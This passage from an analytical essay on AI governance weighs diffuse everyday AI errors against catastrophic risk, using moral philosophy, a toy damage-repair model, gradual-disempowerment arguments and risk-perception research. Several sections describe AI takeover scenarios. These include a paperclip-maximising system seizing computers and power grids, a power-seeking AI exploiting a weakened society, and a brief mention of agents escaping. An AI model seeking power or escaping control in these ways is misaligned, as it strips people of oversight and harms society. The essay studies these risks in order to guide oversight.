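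Šucha describes three ways the effects could combine. In *additive* accumulation, the total is the sum of the separate effects. If three apps each lower a user's score on an attention test by 1 point, together they lower it by 3. In *synergistic* accumulation, the apps make each other's effects worse, so the three together might lower the score by 6. In *threshold* accumulation, one or two apps have no measurable effect, but the third takes the user past a critical level and the score drops by 6.

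A regulator who tested the apps separately would find a loss of 1 point in the first two cases and none in the third. The best remedy also depends on how the effects combine. With additive effects, removing any one app gives back 1 point. With synergy, removing one could give back much more. With a threshold, removing one app out of three might restore the whole score, whereas removing one out of ten might do nothing.

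Šucha separates what studies have found from what he suspects. He considers five areas, and the evidence is strongest for decision-making. Studies link the use of GPS navigation to poorer spatial memory, and people put less effort into memorising facts they know they can look up. People also feel less in control of an action as more of it becomes automatic. The findings on attention are weaker. People who often use several media at once are more easily distracted, but the effects are small. Studies have had mixed results when trying to repeat a well-known finding that a phone's mere presence reduces mental capacity.

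On emotional life, large studies of teenagers find links between technology use and wellbeing that are probably too small to matter clinically by themselves. On social connection and identity, the remaining two areas, Šucha cites research linking personalised feeds to how connected people feel and how they see themselves. Much of the evidence in all five areas is about phones and digital media in general and may not carry over to AI.

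He acknowledges that his claims about whole populations are speculative. He suggests that long exposure to many AI systems could shorten attention spans, weaken people's control over their emotions, make them worse at reading each other, leave them anxious about deciding anything without help, and narrow their sense of who they could become. Democracy, he suggests, would suffer as a result. He says what would count against each hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis about dependence would be weaker if people who hand over many decisions to AI in one part of life decide just as well as before in the others. He also accepts that people have some choice in how they use technology, which they don't have with lead in their water.

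Even very small effects would matter if AI caused them and they reached everyone. Suppose AI tools lowered everyone's concentration by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little for anyone to notice. On a normal curve, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%. In a country of 50 million, that is about 300,000 more people with serious difficulty concentrating. But nobody has shown that such a shift is happening. For now, Šucha's paper is a better reason to fund long-term studies than to reassign inspectors. He seems to agree, since his plan starts with monitoring and he says the case for intensive governance weakens if that monitoring finds nothing.

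### Whether many slight harms outweigh one grave harm

Derek Parfit's argument in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* implies that a dozen companies can each act wrongly even if the harm each does to someone is imperceptible. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by too little to notice. After all thousand have pressed, every victim is in agony. Parfit held that each torturer acts wrongly because each knowingly belongs to a group that together inflicts severe pain.

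Every victim in Parfit's example is seriously harmed, so we can't infer from it what to do when the losses stay slight and fall on different people.

T. M. Scanlon's best-known case is about losses of that kind. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines that equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If they wait the hour until the match ends, his injury won't get worse, but the pain will continue. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, a moral principle has to be justifiable to each person separately. No viewer has a complaint anywhere near as serious as Jones's, and viewers can't combine their complaints into a bigger one.

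Alastair Norcross thinks enough slight harms can outweigh a death. His 1997 article *Comparing Harms* points out that a lower speed limit would save lives and that the main drawback would be inconvenience to a great many drivers. Most people don't think governments must keep lowering the limit until nobody dies. So they seem to accept that enough small conveniences can justify some deaths.

Norcross also argues that one death is less bad than some large number of slightly less terrible injuries, that each of those injuries is less bad than some large number of slightly milder ones, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who accepts every step, and accepts that "worse than" carries over from step to step, has to conclude that some number of headaches is worse than a death. In *Contractualism and Aggregation* (2002), he addressed Scanlon's theory directly and argued that it has trouble explaining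 why numbers matter.

Scanlon's answer to cases like the speed limit is that people may pursue useful projects that carry some risk, such as building the transmitter, if they take reasonable precautions. That is different from leaving someone in agony whom they could free now. The chain is harder for him to answer because he has to say which step fails. Many people find its conclusion so hard to believe that they would rather reject one of the steps without knowing which.

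Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, takes a position between the two, accepting that a death matters more than any number of mild headaches but arguing that tiny risks of death are different. Cutting 300 million people's risk of dying by 1 in 10 million each, about the risk an American accepts on an average car trip, can be expected to prevent 30 deaths.

To test whether it matters how risk is spread, Kelleher imagines two automated firing squads. One will shoot a particular prisoner, and the other will shoot one of 1,000 prisoners chosen at random. There is time to stop only one, and Kelleher sees no moral reason to choose the first, although its prisoner faces certain death and each of the others faces a 1 in 1,000 risk. Kelleher admits that this intuition may be unreliable, but the rival accounts the article examines lead to the same practical conclusion, that prevention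 should take priority when it saves more lives.

These arguments apply to different AI errors:

| AI error | How the harm is spread | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Many apps each slightly weaken the same person's concentration | Imperceptible contributions to one serious loss | On Parfit's view, each maker can be acting wrongly |
| A chatbot wastes ten minutes of 10 million people's time | Slight losses to different people | Scanlon and Norcross disagree about adding them up |
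| Wrong medical advice gives each user a one-in-a-million chance of dying | Tiny risks of a grave harm | On Kelleher's view, the expected deaths add up |
| A tool wrongly stops benefits for 10,000 families | Grave losses to many people | Numbers count on almost any view |

The case for putting everyday harm first is strongest for errors that seriously harm each person affected, and weakest for those that only waste a few minutes of someone's time. A family wrongly refused a benefit may lose its rent money and then its home. Ten thousand such families matter more than ten, and that judgment doesn't depend on adding up trivial complaints. These errors still count as diffuse because they are hard to trace.

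Scanlon's example also supports putting catastrophes first less than it might seem to, because Jones is already trapped, whereas a future catastrophe is only a small risk to each person alive today. Suppose a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 60,000 people in a country of 300 million. Each resident's yearly chance of dying from it is then 1 in 5 million, about the same as the risk from two car trips. Kelleher holds that the strength of someone's claim to help depends on the risk they face beforehand. If so, a family that has already lost its benefits has a much stronger claim than any of those residents. The disaster matters because 300 million tiny risks add up to 60 expected deaths a year, so people who worry about it also need to add up small risks.

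### Benefits and self-correction

Small AI errors usually come with benefits. Suppose each of the 12 billion answers in the earlier example saves people 20 cents on average. The savings total $2.4 billion a year, four times the $600 million that the wrong answers cost. This is a good reason not to ban the systems, but it doesn't show that the errors are acceptable, because a company may be able to remove many of them and keep the benefits.

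A safeguard can also cost more than it saves. If a filter stops half of the harmful answers, it prevents $300 million in harm. It is still worthwhile if it also blocks 5% of the useful answers, which destroys $120 million of benefit, but at 15% the lost benefit is $360 million, more than the harm prevented. Rose gave a similar warning about medicine, where even a rare side effect can outweigh the gain when each person stands to gain very little. He cited a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol drug that seemed to kill more people than it saved. Regulators who want a safeguard on every AI answer should therefore test the safeguard as carefully as the model.

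Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. The hospital that used the health-scoring system may have saved time while some of its Black patients went without care. The Federal Trade Commission's test for unfair practices weighs harm to consumers against benefits to consumers and competition. A regulator who applied such a test only to national totals could approve a system that does most of its harm to one group.

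The other half of the objection is that people correct small errors without help from regulators, and they often do. McKenna and Hartzog point out that when a harmful practice becomes common, people have more reason to adapt to it, through new technology or new law, so a harm can sometimes need less regulation because it is widespread. Stack Overflow made this kind of correction when it banned ChatGPT's answers. Programmers could run the code and see that it failed.

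Most people affected by AI can't run a test like that. Like the people harmed by insecure software in Kolt's account, they may be unable to trace the harm or may lose too little to sue. Smuha notes that consent can be another obstacle, because they may have agreed to the practice in return for something they wanted, even though it also affects other people.

Careful users won't solve this either, because checking an answer is often not worth their time. If one answer in a thousand is harmful and each harmful answer costs the user $50, an unchecked answer costs 5 cents on average. Spending half a minute checking it costs someone who values their time at $20 an hour about 17 cents. Each user is therefore right not to check, even though users together lose $600 million. Kelleher makes the same point about health, arguing that people have little reason to make even a small effort to remove a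 tiny risk, so someone else usually has to act to reduce it.

Lawyers can sometimes act for people harmed by small AI errors. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that lawsuits on behalf of a group can address injuries that show up only in statistics. A rejected job applicant can't prove bias from one rejection, but 40,000 applicants may be able to prove it from the pattern. Somebody still has to suspect the pattern and obtain the records, which the company usually keeps.

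Self-correction works best on errors that users can see, such as broken code. An agency with few inspectors could leave many of those to customers and competitors and spend its time on serious errors that victims can't detect. It could pick 1,000 refused benefit claims at random and have caseworkers decide them again. If 50 of those refusals were wrong, and the programme refuses 200,000 claims a year, then about 10,000 people a year would be losing money they were owed, most of them with no way of finding out.

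## The case that accumulated errors can themselves cause a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, argues that everyday errors can accumulate and cause a catastrophe. The views described so far treat everyday errors and rare catastrophes as separate problems that compete for the same inspectors.

### Two routes to collapse

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

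The usual example of a decisive catastrophe is a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers for their computing power, which makes it more capable, and then takes over factories and power grids. Each gain makes the next one easier, and soon nobody can stop it.

An accumulative catastrophe begins with many AI systems that couldn't cause one on their own. One trading program's mistake might set off automatic selling by others, while fake videos might make people distrust the news. At first, each problem affects only a few connected institutions. As the problems spread, they make each other worse, and the institutions that would normally correct them become less able to do so.

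| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Rapid, through almost everything | Within groups of connected institutions, then between them |
| Why correction fails | The system outpaces every attempt to stop it | Institutions gradually lose the ability to fix problems |
| Final cause | The system's own actions | A triggering event in a weakened society |

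Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals control networks of hacked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the markets, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

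The story doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a weakened society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be an acute catastrophe even for a society that had not been weakened. Private labs in the story also use AI to make deadlier pathogens, which is not a small disruption either. The story is more convincing as an account of how earlier damage could make a large disaster worse.

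### A model of damage and repair

A small model makes the mechanism exact. Let D be the damage a society is carrying at the start of a month, in arbitrary units. It includes things like systems nobody has fixed, debts from wrongly refused benefits, and lost trust. During the month, institutions repair a share r of this damage, while λ new disruptions each add s units:

D(next) = (1 − r)D + λs

Damage stops changing when repairs match new damage, so it settles at λs/r.

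Suppose there are 10 disruptions a month, each adding 1 unit of damage, and institutions repair 20% of the damage each month. Damage settles at 50 units. Suppose also that the society collapses above 120 units and that an ordinary shock, such as a bank failure, adds 30. The society can then survive an ordinary shock only if damage is at 90 or below beforehand.

| | Disruptions a month | Share repaired | Damage settles at | After an ordinary shock |
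|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20% | 50 | 80 |
| Disruptions double | 20 | 20% | 100 | 130 (collapse) |
| Repair halves | 10 | 10% | 100 | 130 (collapse) |
| Both double | 20 | 40% | 50 | 80 |

Halving the repair share eventually does as much damage as doubling the number of disruptions, and leaves society equally fragile. It takes longer, passing 90 units after 16 months instead of 8, but it's harder to notice because an agency that only counted incidents would see no increase.

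The model also implies that small errors contribute to a collapse only if their effects last. If a user absorbs a $50 loss within the month, nothing carries over, and millions of such losses leave the society no weaker. A wrongly refused benefit can do lasting damage if the family falls into debt and stops trusting the office that could help. Because everyday errors can be costly without contributing to a collapse, their total cost in the earlier example, $600 million a year, is a poor guide to how much they contribute.

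So far the repair share has been fixed, which makes the model too optimistic. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains how harms could reduce a society's ability to respond to other harms:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Constant emergencies could use up staff and money, as Covid-19 did in Britain, where at its peak the health system had little capacity to spare.
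- Wealthy people with private hospitals and gated communities might not notice the harm or have much reason to act on it.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what has gone wrong.

Suppose that institutions repair 20% of the damage each month when there are 50 units of it, and that this share falls steadily as damage grows, reaching zero at 200 units.

| Damage | Share repaired each month | Units repaired each month |
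|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 10 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 13.3 |
| 150 | 6.7% | 10 |
| 200 | 0% | 0 |

Institutions can now repair at most 13.3 units a month. With 10 disruptions a month, damage still settles at 50, and only a shock of more than 100 units would push it past 150, beyond which repairs never catch up. With 13 disruptions a month, damage settles at 84, and a shock of 32 units is enough to put repairs permanently behind. A 30% rise in disruptions has cut the shock this society can survive by about two-thirds, which is the kind of fragility Kasirzadeh has in mind.

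With 14 disruptions a month, damage keeps growing even without a shock. If the share of damage repaired stayed fixed, damage would level off at a safe 70 units. Instead, it climbs from 50 to 200 units in about seven years. For about four of those years it is between 80 and 120, rising by roughly one unit a month, which officials could easily mistake for stability. Šucha's threshold accumulation describes a similar pattern in one person's attention.

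These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how quickly repair weakens as damage grows, which nobody has measured for AI. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models a related process in more detail, in which people adapt less well to new kinds of tasks because AI has replaced the exploration they used to learn from. In the model, people may finish today's work faster while their ability to adapt grows more slowly, and beyond a critical level of AI use that ability collapses. If AI instead encourages people to explore, their ability to adapt grows faster. The model is theoretical, but it gives one reason why good current performance could hide a falling repair share.

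### Losing influence without any shock

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them, and companies make things people want because people earn money to buy them. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century.

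If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such institutions to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so can ignore them. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose to competitors that drop it, so the change could happen without anyone intending it. Even if economic growth is high, people might lose influence while staying fairly comfortable, or they might eventually struggle to afford land, energy and food.

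Suppose a government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. This protects people's spending, but it leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because fixing the economy through the state makes it more important that the state stays responsive to its citizens at a time when it has less reason to.

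Unlike Kasirzadeh's argument, this one doesn't require AI to make mistakes. A tool that never misread a form would give a benefits office more reason to dismiss its caseworkers. Reducing the error rate might therefore speed up the loss of human influence. Anyone worried about gradual disempowerment should want inspectors to track who makes decisions and whether people can still overturn them, as well as how often AI gets things wrong.

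Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, applies the idea to how institutions divide their attention. Sahoo argues that once AI systems allocate resources, institutions will treat human deliberation as a slow and expensive step and remove it, leaving nobody able to correct the budget. This differs from the usual view that officials neglect serious problems because more visible but trivial ones distract them, and that better budgeting would help. Sahoo's argument is a forecast about much more advanced AI, so it is a reason to keep people in charge of allocating resources but not a guide to dividing inspectors today.

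Others find the whole scenario unlikely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that it is about ten times less likely than catastrophe from misaligned AI or from extreme concentration of power. It also suggests that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI shares human values, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues would accept that such systems might govern well, but they worry that people would have no leverage if the systems stopped doing so.

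*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If institutions don't, governance proposals that rely on this feedback may fail even before AI weakens it.

### Whether a collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh argues that an accumulative collapse could be existential, even though past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, because the modern world is far more tightly connected. Covid-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

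That reply explains why a collapse could spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would last. The world's economies kept working through Covid-19, and the connections that spread the disease also helped countries share research and vaccines.

Bales gives better reasons to expect permanent harm. A small group could use the disorder to seize power and then keep it with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. People could hand so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back. Or a power-seeking AI that would have failed against a healthy society could succeed against a weakened one. All of these require much more capable AI than a form-reading tool, so accumulated errors would be only one of the causes of a permanent catastrophe.

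Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the accumulated damage leads to a catastrophe that humanity survives. This version is easier to defend and matters just as much for most decisions about oversight, because a collapse that killed millions of people and took fifty years to repair would still justify hiring many inspectors to prevent it.

### Whether people would push back

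In the main later criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both leave out resistance. The feedback loops they describe only make things worse, while real societies also contain feedback that slows change. For example, textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Europe, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so Jedlička expects their futures to diverge.

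In the damage model, resistance would mean that disruptions fall, or repair improves, as damage rises. Suppose that once damage reaches 80, a public outcry makes companies withdraw enough faulty tools to cut disruptions from 14 a month to 10. Damage would then fall back to 50 instead of climbing without limit. Differences between countries would also help, because less damaged countries could assist the others.

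Jedlička overstates the omission a little. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but expect AI-equipped security forces to suppress it. The two sides disagree about which kind of feedback would be stronger, and neither has tested that. Jedlička also warns that resistance could turn into violent conflict, and that societies' past success at correcting themselves doesn't guarantee they'll do so with AI.

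### Accidents that give no warning

Many sceptics think people will deal with slow harms as they appear. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) discusses three common arguments, including a general version of this one, the Checkpoints for Intervention argument. This argument seems especially strong against an accumulative catastrophe, which by definition takes time.

The philosopher Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to explain why those chances might go unused. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose four survival stories came up earlier, think a serious accident is the most likely way to persuade people to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh compares this with banks before a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortages didn't lead to stricter rules. The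 system coped with shocks until its reserves fell past a tipping point.

Vredenburgh also argues that the survival stories leave out a risk. Widespread use of ordinary AI could make institutions fragile even if scientific barriers kept AI from becoming extremely powerful.

Precautionary rules may fail for a similar reason. Suppose a regulator blocks any product with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies release 1,000 products, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance. Every product passes, but together they create a risk of about 1%. Politicians who consider only the next product will always find the risk acceptable, so the regulator would need to assess the products as a group. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle doesn't specify how large that group should be.

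Waiting can also make action less effective. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI with a pandemic. Closing borders works best before officials know much about the disease, and by the time they have good evidence, it may be too late to close them. The comparison applies best to faults that spread quickly, such as a flaw in a widely used trading tool. When damage builds over years, regulators have more time to collect evidence, if they measure the right thing.

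### Evidence that would count against the hypothesis

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulation is too complex to track or predict. She replies that the complexity makes the model more realistic, and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. But a realistic model isn't necessarily usable, because a simulation with enough feedback loops can produce almost any outcome. She also leaves open how to decide when damage has become dangerous.

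As with rare disasters, a decade without a catastrophe would do little to settle whether accumulated errors can cause one. A temporary recovery would also be consistent with the hypothesis, so a useful test has to look for the weakening directly.

Recovery speed is a good first test of the hypothesis. In the model with a fixed repair share, 26% of the extra damage from a shock remains after six months if institutions repair 20% a month, and 53% remains if they repair 10%. Regulators could record how long hospitals, banks and benefits offices take to return to normal after failures of similar size. If those times stayed the same or got shorter over ten years while AI use grew, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Finding that trouble in one sector doesn't make trouble in others more likely would also be evidence against it.

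Comparing places that adopted AI heavily with places that didn't would help to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, such as budget cuts. AI could turn out to increase damage or reduce it. Bales focuses on scenarios that go badly wrong, but acknowledges that AI might help defenders more than attackers and that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation. If AI doubled both the number of disruptions and the share repaired, damage would settle at its original level.

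Gradual disempowerment needs other measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, though they admit that such measures lack an outside reference point. It would count against their view if AI took over much of the work but votes, strikes and boycotts still changed what institutions did as often as before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the concept still needs a clear formal framework, and that long-running studies might then detect disempowerment early.

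*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real use of language models, distinguishes disempowerment from deference. A patient who accepts correct medical advice from a chatbot is deferring to it but isn't disempowered, so counting how often people follow AI advice wouldn't be enough to measure disempowerment. The concern is advice that distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own.

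### Separate systems for separate dangers

Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the development of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring, strict development protocols and coordinated emergency responses. For accumulating harm, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. She also wants safety researchers to give equal attention to how everyday harms combine into larger ones.

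The proposal gives each danger a suitable kind of oversight, but it's only an outline. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how to divide a budget between the tiers, or who could order companies to act when several sectors have each become slightly worse. Giving the dangers equal research attention doesn't imply giving them equal numbers of inspectors, since researchers may need only a small team to find out whether repair is slowing.

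Sharing data matters because a sector regulator can reduce harm in its own field while increasing it elsewhere. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies respond to rules by moving risky activities to places with weaker monitoring. For example, if employment inspectors became strict about hiring tools, companies might outsource screening to contractors the inspectors don't visit. The argument is theoretical, but regulators could test it by tracking complaints across sectors after a new rule takes effect.

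Vredenburgh recommends adapting stress tests from banking, and these would give the network something more definite to measure. Central banks use stress tests to estimate whether banks could meet their obligations after a sudden shock. An AI regulator could ask how many benefits offices would still pay people on time if their shared AI tool failed for a week. If 90 out of 100 offices could do so one year and only 70 the next, the offices as a group would have become more fragile, even if the tool had never failed.

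Repair may also be a better use of money than preventing individual errors. In the first version of the model, cutting disruptions by a tenth lowers the settled damage from 50 units to 45, while raising the monthly repair share from 20% to 25% lowers it to 40. An agency would still need to know what each improvement costs and whether it works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current efforts to help societies withstand and recover from AI harms are uneven and largely untested.

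## Whether public fear should set priorities

Good estimates of harm from AI are scarce, so officials may be tempted to set priorities by what worries the public. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that its priorities followed public opinion more closely than its experts' estimates of risk. Whether following public opinion is a mistake depends on what people mean when they call something risky.

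### How psychologists measure perceived risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident and economic data to estimate how much risk people accept. He assumed that society had found a good balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. He concluded that people tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues doubted Starr's assumption and asked people directly. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reviews the research that followed.

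In the first study, published in 1978, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns and nuclear power. They also rated the hazards on nine seven-point scales, including scales for whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether scientists understand it. Another scale measured whether a hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once, which is close to the distinction between diffuse errors and acute catastrophes.

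Seventy-six people rated 30 hazards on nine scales, producing 20,520 ratings. The researchers averaged these across people to get one score per hazard on each scale, then looked for scales that rose and fell together. For example, people tended to rate voluntary risks as controllable and well known too. Factor analysis is a statistical method that replaces such a group of scales with one combined score. If three scales all correlate with each other at 0.8, one combined score accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 3, or about 87%, of the variation in all three. Factor analysis reduced the nine scales to two combined scores, called factors.

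Slovic described the same two factors in *Perception of Risk* (1987), using a larger set of 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. *Dread risk* combines catastrophic potential, fatal outcomes, lack of control and fear. *Unknown risk* combines novelty, invisibility, delay and lack of scientific knowledge. Nuclear reactors scored high on both and bicycles low on both. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Unknown risk was a weaker predictor of how much regulation they wanted.

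Because catastrophic potential is part of dread, these results suggest people will want more oversight of a rare AI disaster than of small errors that do the same total harm.

### Nuclear power in first place and in twentieth

*Rating the Risks*, a follow-up by the same researchers, compared 15 experts in risk assessment with 95 laypeople: League members and their spouses, students, and members of a business group called the Active Club. Slovic's 1987 article gives the rankings of all 30, from 1 (riskiest) to 30 (safest).

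| | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, while the laypeople's followed it only loosely. League members thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, but still ranked it the riskiest.

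Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year was disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a government assessment, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against it happening in any year.

The size of the imagined disaster can't explain the whole gap. A 1 in 2 million yearly chance of even 100,000 deaths gives an expected 0.05 deaths a year. But *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that opponents of nuclear power also thought a serious accident was likely in their lifetime. If they put the chance at 1 in 50 a year, the expected toll would be 2,000 deaths a year, still far below the 50,000 Americans who died in motor accidents. So even on very pessimistic figures, nuclear power wouldn't come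 first if "risk" meant only expected deaths. The two groups disagreed about the facts and also meant different things by "risk".

The experts' figures were uncertain too. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was certain that the study's margins of error were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much.

### Accidents as signals

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died at the time, and experts expected few or no later cancers. The accident still led to stricter regulation, more expensive reactors and less use of nuclear power around the world. Slovic and his co-authors thought people saw the accident as a sign that engineers didn't understand reactors well enough to control them.

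They tested the idea by asking 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents, which varied in how many people died and in how much the accident revealed about future danger. A crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car, for example, is strong evidence about the safety of every car of that model, while a bus skidding on ice is weak evidence about other buses. The women's ratings of suffering and grief followed the number of deaths. Their ratings of their own worry, and of how much effort should go into preventing a repeat, followed what the accident revealed and had no relation to the number of deaths.

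In a second study, 78 students imagined an accident that killed one or two people in each of 30 activities, and rated how far it would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents. These ratings correlated with dread at 0.58, with unknown risk at 0.71 and with the two combined at 0.92. Squaring these correlations shows that dread accounts for 34% of the variation in the ratings, unknown risk for 50% and the two combined for 85%. The samples were small, and people may react differently to a real accident than to a sentence about one. Still, Slovic and colleagues had good reason to reject formulas that judge an accident only by its death toll.

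Treating an accident as evidence about future risk can be sound reasoning. The escape of OpenAI's agents killed nobody, but if the earlier guess about how informative it was is right, the expected annual harm from a $600 billion disaster rises from $2 billion to $5 billion.

Everyday errors can also reveal a wider problem. If a benefits office already knows that 1% of its refusals are wrong, it learns almost nothing from one more. But suppose a caseworker finds that the office's AI tool misreads every form from people with two employers, and fifty other offices use the same tool. That error deserves an investigation before anyone has calculated the total loss, because every copy of the tool probably has the same fault.

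### How concern spreads and fades

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why some small accidents cause enormous reactions while some large risks cause hardly any. In their account, scientists, journalists, agencies, campaigners and friends all pass on information about a risk, and each stresses some parts and drops others. People then respond with boycotts, protests or demands for new rules. These responses cause further harm, which may fall on people far from the original accident. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, worldwide consumption of the cheese, including that made by French producers unconnected to the contamination, fell by more than a quarter.

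Concern can also fade as information about a risk spreads. The paper's examples include smoking, radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt, which all caused serious harm but little public concern.

*Facts vs. Fears* reports a study in which people estimated the annual deaths from 41 causes. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two American newspapers showed the same bias, publishing more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. The overestimated causes were dramatic, while the underestimated ones killed one person at a time and were common in nonfatal form, a description that also fits many diffuse AI errors.

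The researchers admitted that the influence could run the other way, since editors may print what readers already care about. In either case, a regulator who sets priorities by headlines will probably neglect harms that the press never covers.

Presenting the cumulative risk can partly correct this. Americans had a fatal accident about once in 3.5 million car trips, so a seat belt seemed hardly worth the trouble on any one trip. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, the chance of dying was about 1% and the chance of a disabling injury about 33%. In a pilot study, people who thought about the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts. AI errors could be presented the same way. A tool that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times sounds safe, but someone who acts on two of its answers a day has about a 52% chance of at least one harmful answer in a year.

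Kasperson and his co-authors called their account a framework and doubted that they could yet predict which risks would alarm people. The framework also can't show when a reaction has gone too far. They suggested that public alarm can correct technical estimates that leave out wider losses, such as lost trust in institutions. On this account, then, people who are more alarmed than experts are not necessarily wrong.

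### When fear does damage

Fear can lead people to swap a frightening risk for a larger, familiar one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead. In a 2006 article, *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the twelve months after the attacks with the average for earlier years. He estimated that about 1,500 more people had died on the roads because they were avoiding flying, roughly six times the number of passengers killed on the four flights.

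The estimate depends on the comparison with earlier years and assumes that extra driving caused the extra deaths. Su and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, disputed that assumption. They found no unusual rise in driving nationwide and argued that stress had made people near the attacks drive worse. If so, the attacks still caused deaths away from the scene, but a campaign to get people back on planes would have prevented fewer of them.

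These road deaths were a diffuse harm. About 42,000 people a year died on American roads at the time, so nobody could attribute a particular crash to fear of flying.

Safety measures prompted by public fear can increase risk. Kasperson and colleagues point out that after Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest stages of operation. A scare about AI could also increase risk if a benefits office switched off a tool overnight and its staff had to process thousands of claims by an unfamiliar method. The office should first compare the tool's error rate with that of its replacement.

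### What people fear about AI

Recent AI surveys use parts of the psychometric method. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans to rate statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as raise living standards or regard humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. People thought many of the developments were likely, but often saw high risk and little benefit in them.

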